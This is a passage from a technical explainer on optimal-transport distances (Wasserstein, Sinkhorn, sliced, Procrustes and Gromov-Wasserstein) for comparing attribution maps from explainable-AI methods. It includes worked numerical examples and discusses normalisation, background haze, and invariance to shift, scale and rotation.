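| From pixel 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (*b*) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |

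Most of the mass stays in place. Pixel 1 has 0.2 too much, so 0.1 moves one step to pixel 2 and 0.1 moves three steps to pixel 4. The Wasserstein distance is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.4. The L1 distance between these maps was also 0.4, but only by coincidence. If the last 0.1 of *b* lay at pixel 10 of a longer strip, the L1 distance would not change, while the Wasserstein distance would rise to 1.

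Pixel 1 splits its mass between three destinations. An older version of the problem, named after Gaspard Monge, did not allow splitting, so it has no solution for this example, because three pixels with mass cannot fill four. Leonid Kantorovich allowed splitting in 1942, which made it possible to compare any two maps with the same total mass.

The general formula is

W*ₚ*(*a*, *b*) = ( min Σ *P*ᵢⱼ *D*ᵢⱼᵖ )^(1/*p*)

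where the sum runs over all pairs of pixels *i* and *j*.

- *P*ᵢⱼ is the mass that the plan moves from pixel *i* of the first map to pixel *j* of the second. It cannot be negative, row *i* of the table must add up to *a*ᵢ, and column *j* must add up to *b*ⱼ.
- *D*ᵢⱼ is the ground distance, usually the straight-line distance in pixels.
- "min" means the smallest value over all valid plans.
- *p* is a number of at least 1 that sets how heavily long moves count. The root at the end turns the result back into pixels.

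With *p* = 1, the Wasserstein distance W₁ is the average distance that a unit of mass travels under the optimal transport plan. A value of 5 means that the mass moved 5 pixels on average.

With *p* = 2, the three-step move in the example counts as 9 per unit of mass instead of 3. The optimal plan then avoids it and moves mass in single steps, which gives W₂ = √0.4 ≈ 0.63. Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025) note in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* that a larger *p* makes the distance more sensitive to outliers. For example, if a map has all its mass at one pixel and 1% of it moves 100 pixels away, W₁ between the old and new maps is 1, but W₂ is 10.

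If the ground distance is a metric, so is W*ₚ*. In particular, it is zero only when the two normalised maps are identical.

### The ten-pixel strip again

Pixel-wise measures gave the same result whether a spike moved from pixel 2 to pixel 3 or to pixel 9. Each map has all its mass at one pixel, so only one transport plan is possible and W₁ is the distance the spike moves, which is 1 in the first case and 7 in the second.

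On a strip, W₁ does not even require a search for the best plan. Let *A*ᵢ be the total mass of the first map from pixel 1 up to pixel *i*, and *B*ᵢ the same for the second map. Then

W₁ = Σ |*A*ᵢ − *B*ᵢ|

This works because |*A*ᵢ − *B*ᵢ| is the mass that has to cross the border between pixel *i* and the next one, and each crossing moves that mass by one pixel. For the spikes at pixels 2 and 9, the running totals differ by 1 at pixels 2 to 8 and agree elsewhere, so the distance is 7. For the four-pixel maps, the totals are (0.5, 0.8, 1, 1) and (0.3, 0.7, 0.9, 1), and the differences add up to 0.4, as before.

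The shortcut suits text, where the tokens form a line. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) applies it to the attention weights of translation models. One of the detectors it builds on measures how concentrated the attention over the source words is by computing its distance from uniform attention. It is less clear whether word positions give a sensible ground distance for comparing explanations, since neighbouring words may play quite different roles in a sentence.

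Images have no such shortcut, because their pixels don't form a single line. Reading a map row by row would place two vertically adjacent pixels 224 steps apart in an image 224 pixels wide.

### Four steps from a raw map to a distance

**The scores must be non-negative.** The Wasserstein distance treats each map as a distribution of mass, which can't be negative, so signed maps must be converted first. Researchers can take absolute values, keep only the positive part, or compare the positive and negative parts separately. Three maps on a four-pixel strip show how much this choice affects the distance: *m* = (2, 0, 0, −2), its negative −*m* = (−2, 0, 0, 2), and *n* = (2, 0, 0, 0).

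| Treatment of signs | W₁ between *m* and −*m* | W₁ between *m* and *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 0 | 1.5 |
| Positive part only | 3 | 0 |
| Parts compared separately | 3 for the positive part, 3 for the negative | 0 for the positive part, undefined for the negative |

Taking absolute values makes *m* and −*m* identical, and keeping only the positive part of *m* discards the evidence against the class. Comparing the positive and negative parts separately avoids both errors, but it gives two numbers that someone has to combine, and it fails when one map has no negative scores. Normalising each part to a total of one also discards the balance between them, so a map with very little negative evidence looks the same as one with a lot of it in the same places.

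How to treat negative scores depends on the comparison. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues, 2026) studies gradients in a neural weather model, where a negative score means that a stronger wind at that place would lower the forecast. Scores of either sign mark places that affect the forecast, so absolute values are reasonable if the question is only where the model is sensitive. Stefani and colleagues kept only the positive part for their comparison with human gaze.

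**Dividing each map by its total** gives both maps a mass of one, which the rows and columns of the transport plan require. This step removes the overall strength of the attribution. It also removes the difference between a weaker highlight and a stronger background, since both appear as a smaller share of mass in the highlight.

The Wasserstein distance depends on the choice of **ground distance**, which sets how far apart two pixels are. Straight-line distance in pixels is the common choice, but it ignores the content of the picture. Moving a highlight 10 pixels along a dog's back counts the same as moving it 10 pixels off the dog and onto the grass. An extreme choice is to set the distance between any two different pixels to 1. Only the mass that the maps share at each pixel can then stay in place, and all other mass moves a distance of 1. W₁ therefore equals 1 minus the histogram intersection,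 which gives W₁ = 0.2 for the four-pixel maps.

Computing the Wasserstein distance between two maps involves solving for an optimal transport plan. Most researchers keep only the distance, although the plan is more useful because it shows which mass moved and where. Naumann and colleagues divide a Wasserstein distance among pairs of points, by default in proportion to *P*ᵢⱼ*D*ᵢⱼᵖ. They developed the method for comparing datasets, but the same arithmetic would show whether the distance between two maps comes from the highlights or from the background.

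Two papers apply these steps to the same benchmark but report the result on opposite scales. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, generated images of 64 by 64 pixels containing Tetris-like block shapes, so they knew which pixels carried information about the class. They took absolute values, gave the map and the set of true pixels the same mass, used straight-line distance, and divided the transport cost by the largest distance between any two pixels, about 89. Their score is 1 minus the quotient. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, follow the same steps but report the quotient itself. Both papers call their score EMD, which makes it easy to misread a value such as 0.9, a good score in the first paper but a very poor one in the second.

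Dividing by the largest distance also makes the score depend on image size. If mass moves 9 pixels on average, the quotient is 0.10 for an image 64 pixels wide but 0.05 for the 128-pixel-wide brain scans that Gjølbye and colleagues also used.

When a map is compared with a set of true pixels, the recipe spreads the target mass evenly over all of them, but a network may need only some. *XAI-TRIS* acknowledges this and argues that its measures give little weight to such omissions and more to importance placed on wrong pixels. That holds when the true pixels are close together, but in several of the benchmark's tasks they form two shapes near opposite corners. Suppose the shapes are equally large and 40 pixels apart, and the network decides by looking at one. If a map correctly highlights only that shape, half its mass has to move 40 pixels to the other, which gives a Wasserstein distance of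 20 pixels and lowers the score to 0.78. The paper therefore adds a second measure, the share of the total attribution that falls on true pixels, which doesn't penalise omissions at all.

### Growing with a shift is not the same as ignoring it

People sometimes recommend the Wasserstein distance because it "handles" shifts, which it does by increasing in proportion to their size. If a map slides by *t* pixels without losing mass at the border, W*ₚ* between the old and new positions is exactly *t*. Moving every unit of mass by *t* is a valid plan, so the distance is at most *t*. The centre of mass has also moved by *t*, which requires the mass to move at least *t* on average, so the distance is at least *t*.

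The table shows three ways of treating the bump from the previous section, whose mass is 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 on neighbouring pixels.

| Shift in pixels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram intersection (a similarity) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| W₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| A shift-invariant distance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For W₂ with straight-line distances, the effect of position separates neatly from everything else. Peyré and Cuturi give the formula

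W₂(*a*, *b*)² = W₂(*a*₀, *b*₀)² + (distance between the centres of mass)²

where *a*₀ and *b*₀ are the same maps after sliding each one so that its centre of mass lies at the origin. If the centred maps are 3 pixels apart and the centres are 4 pixels apart, W₂ is 5. Dropping the last term gives a distance that ignores position, which is where the next section starts.

It is often useful for a distance to grow in proportion to how far attributions move. Essafouri and colleagues explain why noise in the input tends to move attributions rather than just weaken or strengthen them. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest value in each small window, so the gradient flows back to that one pixel. When noise makes a neighbouring pixel the largest, the gradient moves there. W₁ measures this as a shift of one or two pixels, whereas top-*k* intersection counts it as a complete miss.

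The Wasserstein distance also tolerates small gaps. In the experiment described earlier, Bylinskii and colleagues punched random holes in gaze maps, and the earth mover's distance rose only 2% of the way to the score of a uniform map. Mass from neighbouring pixels can fill scattered holes by moving only a short distance.

The same tolerance can be a drawback. Bylinskii and colleagues found that the earth mover's distance favours hedged predictions, which fall between the places where people looked. Suppose three objects are at the corners of a triangle with 60-pixel sides, and the true map gives each a third of the mass. A map with all its mass on one object has a W₁ of 40. A map with all its mass on the empty spot in the middle has a W₁ of about 35, so it scores better even though it highlights none of the objects. Pixel-wise measures correctly favour the map that highlights one object.

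### Making it computable

For a map of 224 by 224 pixels, a table of the distances between all pairs of pixels has about 2.5 billion entries and takes up 10 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The transport plan is just as large. The worst-case running time of the network simplex method, a standard exact solver, grows roughly with the cube of the number of pixels, according to Peyré and Cuturi.

Pixels with no mass don't need a row or column, which helps when one map is a small annotated region. In *XAI-TRIS*, a shape made of four blocks of 8 by 8 pixels has 256 pixels, so comparing it with a full map of 4,096 pixels takes about a million entries. Comparing two dense maps of a normal photograph requires approximation.

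**Downsampling** adds up the mass in square blocks and compares the coarser maps. Blocks of 8 by 8 pixels reduce the 224-pixel map to 784 cells and the table to about 615,000 entries. Moving a pixel's mass to the centre of its block shifts it by at most 5 pixels in each map, so W₁ can be off by at most 10. The typical error is smaller, but the comparison misses any movement within a block. Bylinskii and colleagues shrank their maps to 1/32 of their size, which turns a photograph 1,024 pixels wide into 32 columns. That is harmless for blurred gaze maps but would erase most of the detail in a gradient map. Grad-CAM loses little, since a grid of 14 by 14 cells has only 196 scores. Comparing those grids directly, before enlarging them to the image's size, makes the exact calculation easy.

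**Entropic regularisation** changes the problem slightly so that a much simpler algorithm can solve it. It looks for the plan that minimises

Σ *P*ᵢⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ − ε *H*(*P*)

where *C*ᵢⱼ = *D*ᵢⱼᵖ is the cost of a route, *H*(*P*) = −Σ *P*ᵢⱼ(log *P*ᵢⱼ − 1) is the entropy of the plan, and ε sets the strength of the second term. Entropy is high when a plan spreads mass over many routes, so the solution is a blurred version of the cheapest plan. Peyré and Cuturi prove that it always has the form *P*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢ*K*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, with *K*ᵢⱼ = exp(−*C*ᵢⱼ/ε). Only the factors *u* and *v* are unknown, one number per pixel of each map. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds them as follows.

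1. Compute *K*, which is close to 1 for cheap routes and close to 0 for expensive ones.
2. Set every *v*ⱼ to 1.
3. Set *u*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ / Σⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ. Each row of the plan now adds up to the right total.
4. Set *v*ⱼ = *b*ⱼ / Σᵢ *K*ᵢⱼ*u*ᵢ. This corrects the columns but disturbs the rows a little.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until rows and columns are both right to within a small tolerance.
6. Add up *P*ᵢⱼ*C*ᵢⱼ, and take the *p*th root.

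Each round consists of two multiplications by *K*, which graphics processors do quickly. With squared distances on a pixel grid, multiplying by *K* is the same as a Gaussian blur. A program can blur along the rows and then the columns, which takes about 22 million multiplications instead of 2.5 billion and avoids storing the big table.

Regularisation makes the distance too large, because the blurred plan sends some mass along unnecessary routes. Even identical maps get a positive distance. For two copies of the map (0.5, 0.5) on a strip of two pixels, the true distance is 0, but the regularised plan gives 0.27 for ε = 1, 0.12 for ε = 0.5 and 0.00005 for ε = 0.1. A common correction subtracts the average of the two maps' regularised distances to themselves, which brings the distance between identical maps back to zero.

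Peyré and Cuturi show that the excess cost is at most ε times the difference in entropy between the blurred plan and the optimal one. For maps of *n* pixels this difference can't exceed log *n*, which is 10.8 for a 224 × 224 map. Guaranteeing W₁ to within one pixel therefore requires an ε of about 0.09. Then *K* for two pixels 100 apart is about e⁻¹⁰⁸⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero, so programs have to work with logarithms. A small ε also requires many more rounds. Because ε is part of the definition of a Sinkhorn distance, results with different values of ε are not comparable, and a paper that reports the distance needs to report its ε too.

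**Slicing** compares the maps without computing a transport plan. It projects both maps onto a line, computes the distance between the projections with the running totals described above, and averages the results over lines in many directions. Each direction takes little computation, so the method is fast even for large maps.

The sliced distance differs from W₁, and no fixed factor converts one into the other. When a map shifts sideways by 100 pixels, W₁ is 100. Its shadow moves by the full 100 pixels in the horizontal direction but not at all in the vertical one, and the average over all directions is 64. If one map has half its mass at each of two opposite corners of a square with 100-pixel sides, and the other map has half at each of the remaining corners, every unit of mass has to travel 100 pixels. W₁ is again 100, but the sliced distance is only 37. Slicing can therefore reverse a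 ranking, because a shift of 60 pixels has a smaller W₁ than the swapped corners but a slightly larger sliced distance, 38. With too few directions, the error can be worse. The horizontal and vertical shadows of the two corner maps are identical, so those two directions alone give a distance of zero.

### Faint background far away

The main weakness of the Wasserstein distance on attribution maps is that a little mass spread thinly over the whole image can outweigh a difference in the highlights. If one map has all its mass on the object and another has 10% of its mass in faint background that lies 80 pixels from the object on average, the background adds about 8 pixels to W₁. A map with no background whose highlight is shifted by 7 pixels has a W₁ of only 7, so it counts as the closer match. When the highlights match, the background alone makes W₂ at least √(0.1 × 80²) ≈ 25.3 pixels.

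Background pixels can have very low scores and still hold about 10% of a map's mass. Suppose 500 pixels of a 224-pixel map score 1 and all the others score 0.001. The others would be invisible in a heatmap, but there are almost 50,000 of them, so together they hold 9% of the mass. At a score of 0.01, still barely visible, they hold half. The average distance from a pixel in an image of that size to an object in the centre is about 86 pixels, so half the mass in the background would add more than 40 pixels to the Wasserstein distance.

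When both maps have the same background, it cancels out in W₁, because mass that both maps share can stay where it is. But the background leaves less mass in the highlight, which lowers W₁. If half of each map's mass is shared background and the highlight moves 20 pixels, W₁ is 10 instead of 20. Background distorts W₁ most when only one map has it, as when a speckled gradient map is compared with a smooth Grad-CAM map or an annotated region.

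The gaze data of Bylinskii and colleagues show the same tendency. The earth mover's distance from the group's gaze map was 3.48 for one observer's map, 3.72 for a fixed blob in the centre, 4.59 for the gaze map of a different photograph and 6.35 for a uniform map. The order is sensible, but the observer's map was only slightly closer than the central blob, which does not depend on the photograph. *XAI-TRIS*, by contrast, uses the measure because it penalises distant mass heavily, in order to expose methods that assign importance to irrelevant pixels.

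Several remedies exist, but each has a drawback. The table compares a clean map of one object with two other maps. In the first, 10% of the mass has become haze at an average distance of 80 pixels. In the second, the same 10% forms another bright highlight 80 pixels away.

| | Haze | Second highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain W₁ | 8 | 8 |
| Scores below 5% of the peak set to zero | 0 | 8 |
| Ground distance capped at 20 pixels | about 2 | 2 |
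| Partial transport of 90% of the mass | 0 | 0 |

Plain W₁ can't distinguish a haze of faint scores from a second highlight. Thresholding is the simplest remedy, but it assumes that faint scores are noise. A network that recognises a pasture by the texture of the grass may spread real evidence thinly over the whole field. With Integrated Gradients, the scores add up to a difference in the model's output, so deleting a background that holds half the total deletes half of what the map was supposed to explain. The result also depends on the cutoff, and a patch with scores just above it can vanish if they change slightly.

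Capping the ground distance limits how much moving a unit of mass can add to the total. *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* (2016) describes a gaze-prediction benchmark that uses such a cap. All moves beyond the cap count equally, so a miss of 30 pixels is treated like a miss of 200 if both exceed it, as in pixel-wise measures. The cap should therefore reflect the largest displacement that still counts as a near miss.

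Partial transport matches only a chosen share of the mass and leaves out the mass that would have to move farthest. This removes haze, but it can just as readily remove a second highlight. If that highlight is a watermark in the corner that one network has learned to use and another has not, the comparison misses an important difference between them. Partial transport can also give two different maps a distance of zero, so it is not a metric.

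Unbalanced transport lets the plan remove mass in one place and create it in another, with a penalty for each unit removed or created. If both penalties are 10 per unit, no mass travels more than 20 pixels, because removing and recreating it would add less to the total. For maps with equal totals, this is the same as capping the ground distance at 20 pixels. The totals no longer have to be equal, so a researcher can skip normalisation and compare the overall strength of the attribution as well as its position. The size of the penalty determines how much strength counts relative to position. The formula that Bylinskii and colleagues give, for instance, adds the largest distance in the image for every unit by which the totals differ. On a 224-pixel map that distance is 315 pixels, so two maps with the same pattern but totals of 1 and 0.9 would be 31.5 apart. Bylinskii and colleagues normalised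 their maps first, which made this penalty zero.

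## How can the distance be made to ignore position, size and rotation?

When two maps show the same pattern in different places, the Wasserstein distance mostly measures how far apart those places are. To compare only the patterns, a researcher can shift one map onto the other, scale both to the same size, rotate one until it fits best, and measure the distance that remains. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance avoids this alignment by comparing the distances between points within each map, but it takes far more computation.

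For example, map A has equal scores at three pixels, (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 6), with the second coordinate increasing upwards. Map B has equal scores at (25, 0), (25, 6) and (13, 0). Rotating A anticlockwise by 90 degrees, doubling its size and shifting it 25 pixels to the right gives exactly B, so a distance that ignores all three changes should be zero.

| | W₂ between A and B |
|---|---|
| Maps as given | 20.6 pixels |
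| After centring both | 5.1 pixels |
| After bringing both to the same size | 0.89 |
| After turning A | 0 |

The last two values have no unit, because the size step divides all lengths by the size of the map.

### Position

The previous section gave a formula that splits the squared W₂ into a part for position and a part for everything else. Let *c* and *c*′ be the centres of mass of the two maps, and let *x*ᵢ and *y*ⱼ be the locations of their pixels measured from those centres. The squared distance between a pixel of the first map and a pixel of the second is then

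|(*c* + *x*ᵢ) − (*c*′ + *y*ⱼ)|² = |*c* − *c*′|² + |*x*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ|² + 2(*c* − *c*′)·(*x*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ)

Multiplying each term by *P*ᵢⱼ and summing over all pairs gives the cost of a transport plan. The first term is unchanged because the masses add up to one, and the last term vanishes because the average location in each map, measured from its own centre, is zero. Every plan therefore costs |*c* − *c*′|² plus its cost between the centred maps. The same plan is optimal before and after centring, and no other shift brings the maps closer together.

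In the example, the optimal transport plan moves (0, 0) to (13, 0), (3, 0) to (25, 0) and (0, 6) to (25, 6). The squared distances are 169, 484 and 625. Their average is 426, so W₂ is √426 ≈ 20.6. The centres of mass, (1, 2) and (21, 2), are 20 pixels apart. Subtracting 20² = 400 from 426 leaves 26, so W₂ between the centred maps is √26 ≈ 5.1.

Centring first can also make the Sinkhorn algorithm more accurate, because it shortens the distances. Centring reduced the numerical error most when the shift was large in the experiments in *Relative Translation Invariant Wasserstein Distance*.

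The proof depends on squaring the distances, so it works only for *p* = 2. Suppose two maps on a strip each have 90% of their mass at pixel 1, with the other 10% at pixel 11 in one map and pixel 21 in the other. W₁ between them is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The maps' centres of mass are at pixels 2 and 3, so centring moves the large spikes one pixel apart and the small ones one pixel closer together, which raises W₁ to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. On a strip, the best shift for W₁ is the median distance the mass has to move, which is zero here, whereas centring uses the mean.

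*Relative Translation Invariant Wasserstein Distance* also gives a two-dimensional counterexample, but it wrongly places both centres of mass at (0, 0) when they are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If the centres are corrected and distances are measured along the axes, centring gives 8/3 and a better shift gives 2, so the counterexample still holds.

The paper's own distance, RW*ₚ*, is the smallest W*ₚ* over all possible shifts. For *p* = 2, centring the maps gives this minimum. For other values of *p*, the algorithm starts from the centred position and alternates between solving for the transport plan with the shift fixed and improving the shift with the plan fixed, until the distance stops falling. The paper proves that the best shift is never longer than twice the original W*ₚ*, which limits the search, but the algorithm can still stop at a shift that is only locally best.

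Centring the maps and then computing W₁ also gives a valid shift-invariant distance, though another shift may give a smaller one. The centred distance is at most twice RW₁, because at the best shift the centres are at most RW₁ apart, so aligning them adds at most RW₁ to the distance. In practice the difference seems to be small. In a search of 32,073 radar images for storms like a given one, centred W₁ and RW₁ retrieved almost the same storms, in 375 and 1,060 seconds. RW₂ took 48 seconds. The choice between W₁ and W₂ depends mainly on outliers, to which W₂ is more sensitive.

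### Size

The usual measure of a pattern's size in this setting is its root mean square radius,

*r* = √( Σ *a*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ|² )

where *a*ᵢ is the share of the mass at pixel *i*. Doubling the pattern doubles *r*. Dividing the centred coordinates by *r* therefore gives every map a radius of one and removes spatial scaling.

For centred maps with radii *r* and *r*′, expanding the square gives

W₂² = *r*² + *r*′² − 2*S*

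where *S* is the largest average of the products *x*ᵢ·*y*ⱼ that any transport plan can reach. After both maps are divided by their radii, this becomes

W₂² = 2 − 2*S* / (*r* *r*′)

In the example, *r*² is 10 for A and 40 for B, and *S* is 12. The first formula gives 10 + 40 − 24 = 26, as before, and the second gives 2 − 24/20 = 0.8, so the distance is 0.89. Dividing by the radii doesn't change which plan is best either, so one transport plan is enough for the first three rows of the table.

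The result always lies between 0 and √2 ≈ 1.41. *S* can't be negative, because a plan that spreads each pixel's mass over the whole other map, in proportion to that map's scores, already gives an average product of zero. The upper limit makes the result easier to interpret than a distance in pixels.

*Relative Wasserstein Angle and the Problem of the W₂-Nearest Gaussian Distribution* (Wang and Wei, 2026) defines the same comparison as an angle. The two centred maps and a map with all its mass at one point form the corners of a triangle whose side lengths are W₂ distances. By the law of cosines, the cosine of the angle at the single-point map is *S*/(*r* *r*′), which is 0.6 in the example, so the angle is 53 degrees. Wang and Wei developed the angle to measure how far a dataset is from a normal distribution.

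Dividing both maps by their radii avoids two problems that arise if size is treated like position, by searching for the size that brings the maps closest together. If both maps may shrink, the best solution is to shrink both to a point, where every pair of maps has a distance of zero. If only one may change size, the result depends on which. Resizing B to fit A leaves a distance of 2.5 pixels, while resizing A to fit B leaves 5.1.

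### Rotation

Rotation is harder because turning a map can change which pixels should match. In the example, the plan computed before rotation matches the right-angled corner of A to the far tip of B, because both lie in the same direction from the centre. The correct match appears only after A is rotated.

The Procrustes-Wasserstein distance is the smallest W₂ between two point patterns over all rotations and, in its usual form, reflections of one of them. Adamo, Corneli and colleagues (2025), in *An in depth look at the Procrustes-Wasserstein distance*, prove that it is a metric if patterns that differ only by a rotation or reflection count as the same.

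Finding the rotation that best aligns two sets of points is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. It has an exact solution, but *Towards Optimal Transport with Global Invariances* (2018) stresses that this solution requires knowing which points are paired. The pairs are unknown for attribution maps, so the usual algorithm alternates between finding the pairs and finding the rotation.

1. Centre both maps and divide them by their radii.
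2. Find the optimal transport plan *P* between the maps in their current position.
3. Compute the matrix *M* = Σ *P*ᵢⱼ *y*ⱼ*x*ᵢᵀ, which is 2 by 2 for images. It records how the coordinates of matched pixels vary together.
4. Apply singular value decomposition, which factors *M* into *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* are rotations or reflections and Σ is a stretch along the axes. Leaving out the stretch gives the best way to turn the first map, *R* = *UV*ᵀ.
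5. Turn the first map by *R* and repeat from step 2, always computing *M* from the unturned coordinates, until the plan stops changing.

If the determinant of *R* is −1, *R* includes a mirror reflection. To allow only rotations, one flips the sign of the last column of *U* before multiplying.

Neither step can increase the distance, so the procedure converges, but *A Data-dependent Approach for High Dimensional (Robust) Wasserstein Alignment* (2022) notes that such alternation reaches only a local optimum. In the three-point example, the best rotation for the unrotated plan turns A clockwise by 40 degrees, which lowers the distance from 0.89 to 0.66. Solving for the plan again gives the same plan, so the algorithm stops. It misses the perfect fit at 90 degrees counterclockwise because turning that way increases the distance at first.

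| Anticlockwise turn of A | −90° | −40° | 0° | 22° | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₂ | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.52 | 0 |

An image rotation is described by a single angle, so a program can try angles from 0 to 359 degrees in steps of one degree and keep the smallest distance. The best angle is at most half a degree from one that the program tried. Rotating a map of radius one by half a degree changes W₂ by less than 0.009, so the result is at most that much too large. The scan requires solving 360 transport problems, which is feasible for a Grad-CAM grid of 14 by 14 cells. For larger maps, the program can scan in coarser steps and refine the best few angles with the alternating algorithm. If mirror images should count as the same, it also scans the flipped map.

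Rotating a three-dimensional map, such as one for a brain scan, involves three angles, so testing all rotations in small increments is impractical. *Alignment of Density Maps in Wasserstein Distance* (2023), which aligns three-dimensional images of proteins, reports reasonably accurate rotations after 200 steps of a guided search. Covering all rotations densely enough for a near-exact answer would take far too many steps, so the method then refines the rotation locally.

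The other remedy is a better starting point. Adamo and colleagues made 50 altered copies of 2D and 3D shapes, with extra points, noise, a random rotation and a reflection. They counted how often the alternating algorithm recovered the right alignment from four different starts. Starting from a Gromov-Wasserstein plan usually worked. The most reliable start came from treating each shape as a graph and matching points by their position along it, from one end to the other. Aligning the shapes' longest directions was not effective, especially in 3D. It happens to solve the three-point example, where the long axes leave two candidate rotations, 90 and −90 degrees, and 90 is correct.

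Adamo and colleagues also tested whether allowing rotations helps to recognise shapes. They turned 50 handwritten digits, ten each of 0 to 4, into sets of points, then centred them and scaled them to a common size. They sorted the digits into five clusters, using a different distance each time, and scored the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the true digits and about 0 for chance.

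| Distance | Adjusted Rand index | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.41 | 9 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein | 0.55 | 675 |
| Procrustes-Wasserstein | 0.77 | 130 |

The digits were already upright, so the improvement over the plain Wasserstein distance probably comes from correcting small differences in slant. The test was also easier for a rotation-invariant distance because it left out 6 and 9, which look alike when rotated.

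### Comparing distances within each map

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance does not require the maps to be aligned. It compares the distance between each pair of pixels in one map with the distance between the pixels matched to them in the other map.

GW(*a*, *b*)² = min Σ ( *D*ᵢₖ − *D*′ⱼₗ )² *P*ᵢⱼ *P*ₖₗ

Here *D*ᵢₖ is the distance between pixels *i* and *k* of the first map, *D*′ⱼₗ is the distance between pixels *j* and *l* of the second, and the minimum is over all valid transport plans. The formula never uses the distance between a pixel of one map and a pixel of the other.

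Shifting, rotating or mirroring a map leaves the distances between its pixels unchanged. The formula uses no other information about pixel positions, so GW doesn't change either. GW is zero only if some plan matches the maps so that all these distances agree, which for two images means that one is a shifted, rotated or mirrored copy of the other. GW therefore cannot distinguish a pattern from its mirror image, whereas the Procrustes approach can if it excludes reflections.

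GW does respond to size. The distances within map A are 3, 6 and 6.7, and the corresponding distances in B are 6, 12 and 13.4, so GW is √20 ≈ 4.5. Dividing each map's coordinates by its radius makes the two lists identical and brings GW to zero. Dividing by the root mean square distance between two randomly chosen units of mass works equally well, because that distance is always √2 times the radius. Dividing by the largest distance also removes the effect of size, but then a single remote pixel sets the scale.

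Published values are not always comparable because the definitions differ. *Gromov-Wasserstein Correspondences*, from the documentation of the protein-comparison program GWProt, includes a factor of one half, which would turn 4.5 into 2.2. *Sliced Gromov-Wasserstein* (Vayer, Flamary and colleagues, 2019) uses squared distances within each map.

Sources also disagree on whether GW is a metric. *Relative Translation Invariant Wasserstein Distance* says it is not. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) says it satisfies the triangle inequality and is a distance if patterns that differ only by a rigid motion or reflection count as the same. The second statement is right for the exact value, but programs usually compute only an approximation, which GWProt warns can violate the triangle inequality.

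Solvers approximate the Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance because it is much harder to compute than ordinary transport. The objective in ordinary transport is linear in the plan's entries, so the problem is a linear program with reliable solvers. The GW objective multiplies pairs of entries, which can create many local minima. Any plan a solver stops at gives a value at least as large as the true minimum, so two perfectly matching maps can get a positive distance.

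The sum is also large, with about 1.5 billion terms for two grids of 14 by 14 cells. Vayer and colleagues note that evaluating it for a known plan generally takes on the order of *n*³ steps for *n* points, which is about 7.5 million for these grids but over 100 trillion for maps of 224 by 224 pixels. They describe the computation as prohibitive beyond a few thousand points. In the storm search, GW took 11,904 seconds, about 250 times as long as RW₂. The storms it found shared the original's two-cluster structure but sometimes pointed in the wrong direction, as expected from a distance that ignores rotation.

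Scanning the angles therefore looks like the better choice for two ordinary images, because its error is known and each step is a standard transport problem. GW is more useful when the maps have no common coordinates, as with two graphs.

#### Slicing can bring the angle back

Slicing speeds up the Wasserstein distance, so researchers have tried it on Gromov-Wasserstein too. The version by Vayer and colleagues projects both maps onto the same lines and compares the distances within each projection. Shifting a map still doesn't change the result, but rotating it does.

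Sliced GW can change when a shape is rotated. For example, the GW distance between a horizontal bar and a vertical bar of the same length is zero. When both are projected onto a horizontal line, however, the first bar covers its full length and the second only its width, so the sliced distance is positive. *Min Generalized Sliced Gromov Wasserstein* (2026) also lists the lack of rotation invariance as a limitation of slicing with shared directions.

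Vayer and colleagues offer a second version that searches for the rotation with the smallest sliced distance. This restores the invariance but requires the search over rotations that GW was supposed to avoid. *A Novel Sliced Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (Piening and Beinert, 2025) instead starts from a simpler quantity that is never larger than GW. Such a quantity can be built by describing each pixel by how far away the rest of its map's mass is, which rotation doesn't affect, and then matching pixels with similar descriptions. The paper's distance keeps the invariance and avoids the difficult optimisation, but it is only a pseudometric, meaning it can be zero for two maps whose GW distance is positive.

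### What goes wrong on real maps

The three-point example ends at exactly zero, but real attribution maps rarely do, even if they show the same pattern.

**Round highlights have no stable angle.** If a highlight is nearly circular, all rotations fit almost equally well, and noise determines which fits best. Symmetric patterns have a similar problem. *Relative Translation Invariant Wasserstein Distance* gives the example of an equilateral triangle, which fits its copy perfectly at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The distance remains reliable in these cases, because a small change in a map can change the smallest W₂ only slightly, but the angle is too unstable to report as a finding about a round highlight. Shortcuts that first turn each map so that its longest direction is horizontal are riskier, because a slight change in a round highlight can rotate that direction by 90 degrees and change the distance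 too.

**The pixel grid introduces errors.** After a rotation of 30 degrees, most pixel centres fall between the points of the grid. A program can avoid this by rotating the coordinates instead of redrawing the map, but the other map may already show a rotated object on a square grid. Moving each bit of mass to the nearest pixel shifts it by about 0.41 pixels (root mean square). For a highlight with a radius of 10 pixels, this leaves a distance of up to about 0.04 after size normalisation. For a Grad-CAM highlight with a radius of two cells, it can leave 0.2, which someone might mistake for a real difference in shape. Resizing causes similar errors, and a highlight that has moved partly outside the image is no longer a copy of the original.

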